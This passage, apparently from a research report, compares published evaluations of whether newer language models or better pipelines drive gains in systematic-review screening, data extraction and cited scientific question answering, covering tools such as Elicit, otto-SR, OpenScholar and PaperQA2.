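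Recent models still differ in how readily they include a paper. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro when high recall is crucial, and GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini when false positives are the bigger concern. A tool that switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 without changing its prompt could therefore start missing relevant studies, even if GPT-5 were better overall.

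Prompt optimisation can at least partly correct this. Huotala and colleagues describe a 2026 test by Józwiak's team in which it raised every model's recall by 3.7% to 37.1%. The test used the 100 papers on which the models had disagreed most, so the gain on an ordinary list would be smaller. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 91% accuracy, and cost a twenty-fifth as much per abstract as GPT-5.2.

*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) reports a small pilot that directly tested whether the benefit of a pipeline change depends on the model. Adding the output of a separate, smaller classifier to the prompt raised average recall on three drug reviews by 0.8%, whether the model was GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-mini. The addition seems to have helped as much after the upgrade as before, but an effect that small, measured once on three reviews, could not have revealed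 much of an interaction between model and pipeline.

### otto-SR and the human baseline

The best published figures for a complete screening system are for otto-SR, which Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Otto-SR uses GPT-4.1 to screen abstracts and then full texts, according to the project's summary page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, it had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level human researchers screening the same citations had a recall of 81.7% and a specificity of 98.1%.

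That is well above GPT-4o's 90.4% and 94.9% in Sanghera's test. GPT-4.1 is the newer model, but otto-SR was also tested on different reviews, with its own prompts and a full-text stage, and its developers have not published a version with an older model in the same workflow. According to the UBC Wiki, they had not released the tool as of 2026, so outsiders cannot easily try an older model in it.

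Cao's team then screened 146,276 citations from 12 Cochrane reviews. The workflow wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had found 64. If that holds up, some of the inclusions counted as mistakes in tests like Sanghera's are studies that the reviewers should have included. Such tests would penalize a better model for correctly including them, and this would distort the comparison more as models approach human accuracy.

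Human accuracy also varies. In Sanghera's study, three researchers working from the same abstracts as the models had a recall of only 72% to 77.5%. The paper also cites a formal test in which one trained reviewer caught 87% of relevant papers and two caught 97%. A vendor can honestly report that its tool matches human screeners or falls short of them, depending on which figure it uses.

### Elicit's two evaluations

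Elicit has tested its own screening twice and reported much better results the second time. In early 2025, recall was 93.6% and specificity was 62.8%. In May 2026, Elicit reported 97% recall and 93% specificity for abstract screening. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* describes the second test in more detail. It is an abstract for the November 2026 meeting of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research. Four of its eight authors work for Elicit and four for the drug company Pfizer. One of the Elicit employees, Prasad, also wrote the company's post about the evaluation. All the figures therefore come from Elicit, either alone or with Pfizer.

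| | Early 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 58 published reviews | 108 Cochrane reviews |
| Relevant papers | Papers that a language model picked out as included in the review | 931 studies that the Cochrane authors included |
| Irrelevant papers | Results from Consensus, minus any that a language model thought too relevant | 5,162 papers from reconstructed MEDLINE searches |
| Criteria | Generated for the test | Each review's own |
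| Screening model | Unnamed | New, unnamed |
| Recall | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Specificity | 62.8% | 92.5% |

The new models may not have caused any of the rise in recall. Elicit found that badly generated criteria caused about half of the wrong exclusions in 2025, and estimated that recall would have been about 96.4% with correct criteria. The 2026 test used the reviews' own criteria instead of generated ones. The remaining difference between the two years is half a point, which is smaller than the 2026 figure's margin of error of about one point either way, based on 931 relevant papers.

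The 30-point rise in specificity is too large to dismiss like that, but the irrelevant papers had changed completely. One of the 58 reviews in 2025 was about lithium for bipolar depression. Elicit searched Consensus for the review's question and used the results as the papers to reject. Even with the most relevant results removed, many of these would have been about lithium and mood. The 2026 papers came from MEDLINE keyword searches, which are broader and return many papers that are easy to reject. The old model would probably have scored higher on the 2026 papers.

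Specificity can depend heavily on the papers and the task. In the same 2026 evaluation, Elicit had a recall of 99.5% and a specificity of 70.1% on 377 full texts from 74 reviews, meaning it wrongly excluded one of 213 relevant papers and wrongly included 49 of 164 irrelevant ones. Irrelevant papers that reach a full-text check tend to closely resemble relevant ones, so a specificity of 70% there can reflect the same ability as 93% on abstracts. Two more wrong exclusions would have brought recall below Cochrane's 99%.

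The errors also leaned heavily towards keeping papers. The tool judged individual criteria correctly 94.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen evenly and a single failed criterion had been enough to exclude a paper, it would have rejected about 15% of the relevant papers even with only three criteria per review. It actually rejected one relevant paper. Something in the prompts, the model or the rule that combines the criteria makes the workflow tend to keep doubtful papers, and Elicit could change the strength of that tendency in any release.

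Elicit puts two human reviewers at 98% recall and 69% specificity on abstracts, and concludes that its tool alone approaches their accuracy. But the ISPOR abstract reports no results from human screeners on the same papers, and 69% specificity is far below the 95% to 98% that human screeners reached in the tests by Sanghera's and Cao's teams. Elicit's test also makes the tool's precision look high, because 15% of the papers in the set were relevant. About 70% of the abstracts the tool kept were relevant. In Sanghera's collection, where 0.2% of papers were relevant, the tool's recall and specificity would give a precision of about 3%.

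Elicit changed the screening workflow in the same release, so even repeating the 2025 test on today's product would not isolate the effect of the model. Isolating it would require running the 2025 screening models on the 6,093 abstracts of the 2026 test, inside the 2026 workflow. Only Elicit is in a position to do that, and it has published no such result.

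## Whether a newer model extracts data more accurately

Even when models extract the same facts from the same papers, comparing their scores may be unfair, because a model may receive only the text that another program managed to read from the PDF. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024) compared the browser versions of Claude 2 and GPT-4 on ten articles from a completed systematic review. Claude 2 got 96.3% of the facts right and GPT-4 got 68.8%. GPT-4 needed a third-party plug-in to read the PDFs, and the plug-in caused most of its errors. When the researchers gave both models selected text from the PDFs, GPT-4 got 100% and Claude 2 got 98.7%.

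A company that replaced GPT-4 with Claude 2 could have credited the better model with a 27-point gain in accuracy, though a better PDF reader would probably have produced a similar gain. Giving the model selected text makes the task easier because it no longer has to find the right passage. But GPT-4 could clearly extract the facts from that text, even though the researchers had developed their prompts using only Claude 2.

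### A newer model with the same prompts

Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, swapped one model for another in the same system. The system fills in a review's whole extraction sheet without human help. The sheet has 67 fields, including 58 for numbers and nine for text, such as the country or study design. The team developed the prompts with GPT-4o on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, then ran GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and o3 (April 2025) with the same prompts on five newer insomnia trials.

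| | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on numbers | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy on text | 68.8% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on all fields | 61.6% | 75.3% |
| Required facts for which the model gave any value | 92.2% | 93.5% |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 removed about a third of the errors. The newer model improved because the values it gave for required facts were right about 80% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The last row barely changed, so the improvement did not come from finding facts that GPT-4o had overlooked. The gains on numbers and text were similar, so numbers remained harder to extract than text.

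The improvement is probably real, because GPT-4o helped write the prompts, so they should have suited it at least as well as they suited o3. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The comparison used only five trials, and the paper's reported spread is across ten versions of the prompts, not across papers. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on trials from the original set, 11 points higher than on the five new ones, so changing the papers changed the score nearly as much as changing the model did. The reference data also include some figures the reviewers obtained by writing to the trials' authors, which no model could find in a PDF.

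Kataoka and colleagues also kept GPT-4o and changed the method. Their standard method was to ask for every field at once. In the alternative, they asked for four fields at a time, and asked again about any field for which GPT-4o found nothing.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | All fields at once | Four at a time, asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Ten psoriasis trials | 84.4% | 96.3% |
| Insomnia trials, numbers only | 72.3% | 54.9% |

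On the psoriasis trials, the alternative cut the errors from 25 to six out of 160 facts, which raised accuracy to 96.3%. The biggest change was in the number of patients analysed. GPT-4o got this right for two trials with the first method and nine with the second. A trial may randomise 120 patients and analyse 104, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. These appear to be the same ten papers as in the plug-in comparison, where Claude 2 also scored 96.3%, so better questioning made up the whole gap without a newer model.

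The same method did badly on the insomnia trials because many of their fields should have stayed blank. When asked a second time, GPT-4o nearly always supplied a number, leaving only 2.8% of these fields blank, compared with 70.4% when it answered everything at once. A stronger model might be better at leaving these fields blank when asked again, but the team tested o3 only with the standard method.

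*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) compared how well three models from different companies, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, extracted data from 58 trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The trials came from six meta-analyses (reviews that pool the numerical results of many trials). All three models were usually right when they gave a value, but they left out many values.

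The researchers tried three remedies: asking each model to check its own work, merging the three models' answers by majority vote, and writing customised prompts that named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed, such as bone mineral density at the hip. The customised prompts helped most, raising recall by up to 15%, partly because the generic prompt did not specify which outcomes to extract. Merging the models' answers brought a separate gain, which Li and colleagues describe as complementary to the gain from better prompts. Gemini graded the answers, including its own, without being told which model had written them, and its grades matched those of human reviewers for 96% of a sample of 900 fields.

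### The leading models in 2026

The models in those tests are now old. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through one extraction system on 125 studies from medical and dental reviews. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. On each of the four sets of studies, the best and worst models scored less than 0.05 apart. Scores varied much more between sets, from about 0.75 for studies of tests for oral cancer to about 0.9 for trials of antibiotics in jaw surgery.

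Kosuri and colleagues conclude that the definition of each field matters far more than the choice of model. In their system, every field has a short description and can also have hints about where to look, rules such as "return the analyzed N, not the enrolled N", and examples. Adding these extras raised the score in 40 of 51 comparisons. Most of the results support the conclusion only weakly, though, because the median gain was 0.014, which is smaller than many of the gaps between models. One form about oral cancer tests accounts for much of the average gain of 0.049. Without the extras, Claude's score on that form fell from 0.724 to 0.247, and the other two models did about as badly. Even a leading 2026 model apparently can't guess requirements that the review team hasn't stated.

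The paper's detailed results also clearly show that the effect of changing the model depends on the pipeline. These are the scores for the treatment fields in trials of gum disease, with the first column calculated from the published gains.

| | Description only | With hints, rules and examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.483 | 0.790 | +0.307 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.703 | 0.819 | +0.116 |
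| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.881 | +0.065 |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude would have raised the score by 0.33 with the bare descriptions but only 0.09 with the full ones. This is the most extreme case among 17 forms. On most of the others, neither changing the model nor using the full descriptions made much difference. On one form about ibuprofen trials, the full descriptions helped Claude and hurt GPT-5.5, reversing which model scored higher.

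These results probably overstate how well the full definitions work, because the team refined them on papers from the same reviews it later used for scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged about a third of the comparisons, including some of its own answers. The three models are rivals, so the test doesn't measure how much any of them improved on its predecessor. The team has released its papers and scoring software, so someone could add GPT-4o or an older Claude to the test.

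A much smaller test seems to contradict the finding that the workflow around the model matters little. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to fill in a table of results from one lung cancer trial in a single step. The model got only 55.6% of the survival entries right. It left out one subgroup of patients, and in two others it swapped the survival times of the treatment and control groups. Every entry was right when the team put the same model into a workflow that first sets the table's rows and columns, then has the model reread the paper to correct its own entries.

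In contrast, Kosuri and colleagues found that replacing their multi-step system with a single prompt changed the overall score by at most 0.036, sometimes for the better. Their single prompt was hand-tuned and kept all the field definitions, so it already included much of what Ren's workflow produces in its first steps. Their result also covers 125 studies, whereas Ren's team picked one table to illustrate a failure. Several members of Ren's team work for HopeAI, which helped develop the system. Their example does show that a 2026 model can still confuse two arms of a trial. Ren's team says that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, makes fewer such errors but costs more as the number of papers grows.

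### Independent tests of Elicit

Elicit's data extraction has had more outside testing than that of any other commercial literature tool discussed so far, but none of the tests below established which base model was running.

*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method* (Meliante, Coco and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Elicit could recreate the tables in four glaucoma reviews. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) covers the population, study design and one review-specific outcome for 30 articles from three reviews, all extracted on 5 July 2024. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) covers seven fields from 20 healthcare trials, extracted in August and September 2024. *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction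 in systematic reviews*, a preprint by Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, reports the broadest test, covering seven reviews in ecology and other life sciences. The team ran its main test before mid-May 2025.

| Test | Treatment of incomplete answers | Result for Elicit |
|---|---|---|
| Meliante and colleagues | Imprecise and missing answers both count against accuracy | 51.4% accurate, 13.7% imprecise, 22.4% missing, 12.5% incorrect |
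| Helms Andersen and colleagues | An answer with one missing item counts as correct | 92% precision, 92% recall |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Incomplete answers have their own category | 29.3% more than the human, 20.7% equal, 45.7% partial, 4.3% wrong |
| Lagisz and colleagues | Right or wrong, with partial matches judged field by field | 86.6% accurate |

In a fifth test, a team led by Scott Spillias at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used Elicit and two of its own set-ups based on GPT-4 Turbo to answer 11 questions from 33 papers on managing fisheries. According to Elicit, the team's August 2024 preprint found that Elicit missed almost nothing and gave consistently better answers than the other two. Lagisz and colleagues add that the graders rated answers as poor, fair or good, and left out papers that didn't contain the answer. This excluded the cases in which a tool should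 report finding nothing. The company IntuitionLabs reports in a blog post that the test also found 27% false positives, which qualifies Elicit's favourable summary. The comparison suggests that Elicit beat a plain use of GPT-4 Turbo, but Elicit's own model isn't named, so it's unclear whether the advantage came from the model or the pipeline.

Helms Andersen and colleagues found that Elicit had little advantage over a general chatbot. With the same prompts, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had a precision of 91% and a recall of 89%. The difference in recall was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval −5.2 to 11.9). The two tools made the same mistake in only one of 90 extractions. Most of the errors that only ChatGPT made involved running text, while most of those that only Elicit made involved tables. A reviewer who compared their answers and checked every disagreement could therefore have caught nearly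 all the errors.

### Why the results run from 51% to 99%

The same answers can produce very different scores depending on how they are graded. By Bianchi's figures, Elicit matched or exceeded the human reviewer in 50% of cases and was not wrong in 95.7%. In the glaucoma test, 989 of the 1,274 answers contained something, and 830 of those were accurate or only imprecise. Leaving out the missing answers and accepting the imprecise ones would have raised the test's score from 51.4% to 84%.

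The highest accuracy in the range, 99.4%, comes from results Elicit publishes from VDI/VDE, a German organisation, with 1,502 correct extractions and nine incorrect ones. That count has no category for missing or partial answers. The figure may well reflect how rarely Elicit gave a false value in that project, but it can't be compared with results from a test that penalises every omission.

The low glaucoma score is probably due in part to the age of the Elicit version tested. Meliante and colleagues published their study in September 2025 but date their research to 15 February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. If they extracted the data at about that time, the test is weak evidence of how accurate Elicit was in 2025. The date doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from the model, because Elicit also changed how it reads papers.

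In 2024, Elicit could not read figures and limited data extraction from tables, although trial results often appear in both. Some tests reduced the problem by making the task easier. Lagisz and colleagues didn't ask for the numbers needed to calculate a treatment's effect, and they dropped PDFs that Elicit couldn't read. Helms Andersen and colleagues excluded scanned articles and didn't penalise either tool for missing values that the human reviewers had measured from graphs. Elicit now says that it extracts data from charts, tables, diagrams and photos. A newer model that understands images may have made this possible, but only because the pipeline now gives it the images.

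The wording of a question can affect accuracy even when the answer is in plain text. Lagisz's team started from the seven reviews' own descriptions of their fields and found that many were vague. Elicit counted a mention of ethics approval as evidence that a study had a registered protocol, though human reviewers treat the two separately. The team rewrote each prompt up to five times, testing it on eight papers, until Elicit got at least seven right. This worked for 70 of 90 fields. On eight new papers, only 48 of those 70 fields still met the standard, so some of the earlier success came from fitting the prompts to the first eight papers.

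### What happened when Elicit changed its extraction mode

The ecology study included an unplanned test of an upgrade. On 16 May 2025, Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for all users, the change it credited to its models in an email to customers. Lagisz and colleagues had already finished their main test in the standard mode, and in June they repeated it with the same papers and prompts.

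The researchers also had colleagues repeat the standard test from other Elicit accounts, which provides a baseline for how much the answers vary without an upgrade. Setup mistakes in the later rounds eliminated three fields, leaving 536 answers.

| | Standard mode, other accounts | High-accuracy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (86.6% in the main test) | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| Same value as in the main test | 89% | 77% |
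| Same supporting quotes | 37% | 10% |
| Same explanation | 29% | 0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 19 answers | 60 answers |
| Changed from wrong to right | 10 answers | 26 answers |

(The paper gives 46% for matching quotes between accounts, but its own counts are 200 matches and 248 mismatches out of 536. The 46% seems to be the share that differed.)

Even without an upgrade, a colleague with identical prompts and PDFs got a different value about one time in ten, though many of those differences were only in wording. Quotes changed much more often than values did, so two reviewers using quotes to check the same correct value from Elicit may be looking at different passages.

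In the high-accuracy mode, more answers changed, and more of them got worse than got better. The researchers call the fall in accuracy almost significant (p = 0.053), but their test treats the two rounds as unrelated, even though both used the same 536 questions. A more sensitive test compares the 60 answers that became wrong with the 26 that became right, and chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. The overall accuracy figures imply a net loss of about 24 answers instead of 34, which would still be unlikely to occur by chance.

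The new mode wasn't necessarily worse at extraction. Lagisz's team had spent up to five rounds fitting each prompt to the old mode and had kept only the fields on which the old mode did well. They didn't do the same for the new mode. Some of its errors also seem to come from inferring too much. For example, when a methods section said that two of the authors had screened the papers, the new mode concluded that the study had a statement of author contributions. A prompt rewritten for the new mode could have prevented this error.

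For a researcher in the middle of a review, though, the old prompts matter most. Someone who tested them in April and kept using them in June would have had more errors than expected, even though the upgrade was marketed as improving accuracy. Elicit hasn't published what changed inside the mode, so it's unclear whether the drop in accuracy came from a new base model, new prompts or extra steps.

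### A randomised trial and the human standard

Elicit cites a randomised noninferiority trial, published as a preprint, in which Elicit's hallucination rate of 1.0% "matched experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points". Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the usual one by more than a margin chosen in advance, so a wide margin makes the test easier to pass. Elicit's announcement is a vendor's summary and doesn't give the margin, the base model or the number of facts that either side missed.

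A low hallucination rate means only that an extraction tool rarely invents facts, which it can achieve by leaving more fields blank. Definitions of hallucination also vary. Helms Andersen and colleagues found what they call confabulations in four of Elicit's 90 extractions in 2024, but their count included mislabelled and rounded values, and each extraction could contain several numbers.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared people who had a model's help with people who worked alone, and blinded adjudicators decided who was right. Across 9,341 facts from 63 studies, the assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%. Major errors occurred in fewer than 3% of cases with either method.

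Humans do much better than that on simpler facts. Lagisz and colleagues had two researchers independently record 26 fields, most of them about reporting, such as whether a paper has a conflict-of-interest statement. The two disagreed on 1.9% of the answers for papers in the main test, while Elicit differed from the agreed answer on 10.6%. So Elicit still had clear room to improve in early 2025, even on facts that take no expertise to find.

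### Which errors a better model could fix

The room for improvement has probably shrunk. In Elicit's own test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.5% on extraction and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.4%. The higher score is close to the 96% that Elicit claims for its product on basic fields. Even if those figures hold elsewhere, eliminating the remaining errors would be useful. A review of 100 papers with 20 fields each has 2,000 entries, so a 4% error rate leaves 80 wrong entries that someone has to find.

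Kosuri and colleagues provide the best evidence about the disagreements that remain in the harder fields. They examined 1,003 cases where the 2026 models differed from published reviews, and an expert checked the cause of each.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The review's own entry was wrong, blank or miscoded | 27% |
| The reviewers followed an unwritten convention, such as calculating a value or reading it off a graph | 24% |
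| The field had two reasonable readings | 11% |
| The two answers differed only in form | 6% |
| The model made a real error | 30% |
| Unclear | 2% |

A better model could fix the 30%. Slightly over half of these errors were values taken from the wrong place, such as the wrong treatment arm, time point or column, and the rest were omissions. o3 seems to have made fewer errors of the first kind than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, since it gave about as many values but got more of them right. But Ren's workflow also corrected such errors without a change of model, so a company could choose whichever option is cheaper.

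Better instructions should resolve many of the conventions and double readings, which together make up 35%. An upgrade alone can't determine whether a review needs the dose as printed or converted to another unit. Nor will an upgrade raise the score on the 27% where the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. On the antibiotic trials, Claude scored 0.898, about 0.10 short of perfect. If only 30% of that shortfall came from real model errors, a flawless model would gain about 0.03. This is a rough estimate, since the team deliberately sampled low-scoring fields, but it suggests that published reviews are becoming too inaccurate to measure further progress.

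Accuracy has much more room to improve on fields that require a judgement about what is relevant. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) used the protocol of a complex scoping review, which maps a research area instead of answering a single question, as the prompt. Every citation detail the model supplied was correct, but it returned only 26 relevant excerpts from ten sources, where a human reviewer had found 206. Extending the instructions raised the number to 47. In Bianchi's test, Elicit similarly gave only partial answers about the effects of treatment for 19 of the 20 trials. A stronger model might choose excerpts more as an expert would, but none of these studies compared an old and a new model on that kind of field.

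Even basic facts extracted by current systems still need checking. *ReviewPilot* (October 2026) is a system for screening and extraction. People who compared its entries with the original papers had to restore participant counts and remove labels that the papers didn't support.

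## Whether written answers gain more from the model or from retrieval

A written answer is harder to judge than an extracted sample size, which a reviewer can check against one number in the paper. The answer can fail in three separate ways. It is *correct* if its statements are true, *complete* if it covers what the reader needs, and *supported* if the cited papers back the sentences that cite them. Suppose three trials have tested lithium for bipolar depression and two found no benefit. An answer that accurately reports only the third trial is fully supported, but it is incomplete and will mislead the reader. A model writing from memory may give a correct and complete answer with no usable citations.

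Engineers have the most control over whether the cited papers support an answer's sentences. They can number the retrieved passages and instruct the model to write only from those, and ordinary software can then catch any invented paper. Catching a real paper cited for the wrong sentence takes another step, in which a model compares each sentence with its passage and corrects the sentence or the citation. The base model often does this check too, so upgrading it can change both the writing and the checking. These checks can't make an answer complete if the search missed two of three relevant trials.

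### Adding a pipeline to GPT-4o

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, November 2024) is now an old system, but its developers ran several models without retrieval, with simple retrieval and in a full pipeline. They split 45 million open-access papers into about 234 million passages of 250 words and stored a vector for each passage. For each question, an embedding model trained on scientific text fetches the 100 closest passages. The base model also writes keywords for a search of Semantic Scholar, and a web search adds up to ten results from academic sites.

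A reranker then reorders the passages, partly by citation count, and keeps at most three from any one paper. The base model receives the top ten and writes a draft, along with up to three comments on it, such as that the answer leaves out a type of study. If something is missing, the model writes a new search query. It revises the draft for each comment in turn, then checks whether the passages support its claims and adds any missing citations.

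Asai and colleagues tested whether written answers gain more from the model or from retrieval, using 100 computer science questions. For each question, experts had listed the key points of a good answer, 4.4 on average. The table compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4o.

| | Llama: correctness | GPT-4o: correctness | Llama: citations | GPT-4o: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 44.9 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
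| Retrieved passages added to the prompt | 48.5 | 52.4 | 24.5 | 31.1 |
| Full pipeline | 52.5 | 57.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 |

The citation score is an F1 that combines the share of claims that have adequate citations with the share of citations that support their claims. In the correctness score, 60% is for covering the experts' key points, which is closer to completeness than correctness, and the other 40% is for length, expertise, citations and excerpts.

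The pipeline raised GPT-4o's correctness by 12.7 points, which Asai's team gives as 12% in the abstract. Adding passages to the prompt accounts for 7.4 of those points, and the rest of the pipeline for 5.3. Some of the gain probably comes from the credit for citations, because GPT-4o cited few real papers without retrieval. About 79% of the computer science papers and 95% of the biomedicine papers it cited from memory did not exist.

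Replacing Llama with GPT-4o added almost nothing without retrieval but 5.2 points in the full pipeline. By the Shapley formula, the model accounts for 21% of the total gain of 12.8 points. The interaction between model and pipeline is positive here, whereas it was large and negative for AstaBench's cited answers. GPT-4o may have been better at using good passages, while in AstaBench the specialised pipeline mostly kept a weak model from failing. The whole gain on citations came from the pipeline, in which GPT-4o scored 6.4 points below Llama. Differences of five or six points on 100 questions could partly be noise, though. The two models were also released within three months of each other, so this comparison does not measure an upgrade over time.

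Asai and colleagues also removed one step at a time, both with GPT-4o and with OpenScholar-8B, a version of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained for the task.

| Step removed | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citations | 8B: correctness | 8B: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Feedback loop | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
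| Citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| Special training | – | – | 49.4 | 42.3 |

Choosing the right passages mattered most. Without the reranker, GPT-4o's answers were no more correct than when it just received passages and wrote an answer, so the feedback loop and the citation check didn't make up for badly chosen passages.

The feedback loop helped GPT-4o but not the 8B model. Asai's team takes this as a sign that stronger models gain more from criticising their own work. Another possible reason is that the team had trained the 8B model on answers that a larger Llama model produced with the same loop, partly so that the small model could do well without the loop.

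The training raised the citation score less than the pipeline did. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.1 with passages in its prompt and 42.3 in the full pipeline, and the training raised this to 47.9.

The best number of passages to retrieve can also depend on the model. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B improved when it got ten passages instead of five, but got worse with more. The trained version still performed well with 20, and the 70B model also handled long inputs better. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the passage limit chosen for the old one may miss part of the benefit.

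### What experts preferred

Asai's team then tested the systems on 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers by other experts, who had spent about an hour on each, and rated every answer from 1 to 5.

| | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Coverage | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 4.06 | 4.63 |
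| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 4.30 | 3.82 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 4.38 | 4.47 |

Adding the retrieval pipeline to GPT-4o more than doubled its win rate. Within the pipeline, replacing the 8B model with GPT-4o raised the win rate by 19 points. The 8B model with retrieval already covered more than GPT-4o did alone, so the switch to GPT-4o barely changed coverage, but it made the answers much better organised.

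Length could have biased the scientists, since OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the experts'. The team checked this by shortening 50 of the OpenScholar answers to about the length of an expert's. The scientists still judged 75% of the shortened answers equal to or better than the experts', compared with 77% of the full ones.

The win rates are a weak measure of support. In a sample of 59 explanations for the scientists' choices, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The win rates also compare retrieval only with no retrieval. Most tools now search before they answer, so their makers need to know how much improving retrieval would help, which the win rates don't measure.

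### Steps that need a strong enough model

Some pipeline steps only work once the model is good enough. FutureHouse's PaperQA2 depends on one such step, in which a model summarizes the relevant content of each of the 30 passages closest to the question and scores its relevance. The model that writes the answer receives only the highest-scoring summaries. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), the developers tried different models in this step while still using GPT-4 Turbo to run the searches.

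Skarlinski and colleagues tested whether PaperQA2 answers more accurately when the model summarizes passages first. They used LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The test measures correctness and gives little weight to completeness. With GPT-4 Turbo, the summaries clearly raised accuracy. With GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B, accuracy was lower with summaries than with the raw passages. Skarlinski and colleagues conclude that a model must reach a threshold of comprehension before the step is worth including. An engineer who tried the step with GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been right to drop it, but might not have retested it after upgrading the model.

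Differences between the stronger models were smaller. The team wrote the questions in two batches. They wrote the second after most of the engineering was done, to check that they hadn't fitted the system to the first.

| Model | First 147 questions | Later 101 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 63.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 59.4% |

Accuracy fell when the team replaced the agent, which can search again, with a fixed sequence of steps. It rose when the model summarised 10 passages instead of one, but going from 10 to 30 added little. A more sophisticated PDF parser made no significant difference, probably because most questions depend on a single passage.

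PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.7% for the original PaperQA. The older system used GPT-3.5 Turbo for its summaries, considered fewer passages and couldn't follow citations. PaperQA2's 29-point lead therefore reflects both a better model and a better pipeline, and the summarising step suggests that the benefit of each depended on the other.

PaperQA2 declined to answer 22% of the questions. When it chose an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time. Biologists with a week and full internet access were right 73.8% of the time when they answered, and got 67.7% of all the questions right.

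In a separate test of whether sources supported the text, the team had PaperQA2 write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Four experts graded statements from these articles and from Wikipedia without knowing which were which. Of PaperQA2's statements, 13.5% cited a source that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. In 12 of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, it had misread the source or overstated what the source showed. In another ten, the claim was probably right but the citation was missing, misplaced or too broad. A citation check could fix many of those ten by moving the citation, but fixing the 12 would require a model that reads sources more accurately, either to write the articles or to check them.

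More recent systems also need both capable models and good pipelines. *SciLENS* (2026) gave all the models the same search tools and database of 12 million papers. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B did badly before any special training, often because it failed to interpret what the tools returned or to use one search to inform the next. Performance also fell sharply when the retrieval tools were removed.

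Other parts of a pipeline besides retrieval can help a recent model. In *ScholarStack* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max answered questions from a fixed package of evidence, without further searching, and scored higher when it followed a set procedure for combining evidence across papers. However, the developers had switched off the model's reasoning mode for their comparisons, and a model that reasons at length might already do some of what the procedure adds.

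### The small model against newer ones

OpenScholar, which runs a small 8B model in a specialised pipeline, beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o had no retrieval, but a newer general model with basic search tools has since overtaken it. On the ScholarQA-CS2 reports in AstaBench, OpenScholar scored 58.0, while GPT-5 in the simple ReAct agent scored 79.8. OpenScholar predates the test, so some of the gap may come from the test's strict rules on format and quotations.

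In the result for *Nature*, OpenScholar scored 57% and GPT-5 with web access scored 55%. The 57% may well be for OpenScholar with GPT-4o, because it is very close to what that version scored in 2024 and well above the 51% OpenScholar scored with the 8B model. If so, it is evidence about the pipeline and not about the small model.

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes OpenScholar as the groundwork for Scholar QA. Scholar QA scored 87.7 in AstaBench with the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30 points above the 8B OpenScholar system, but both the model and the pipeline had changed.

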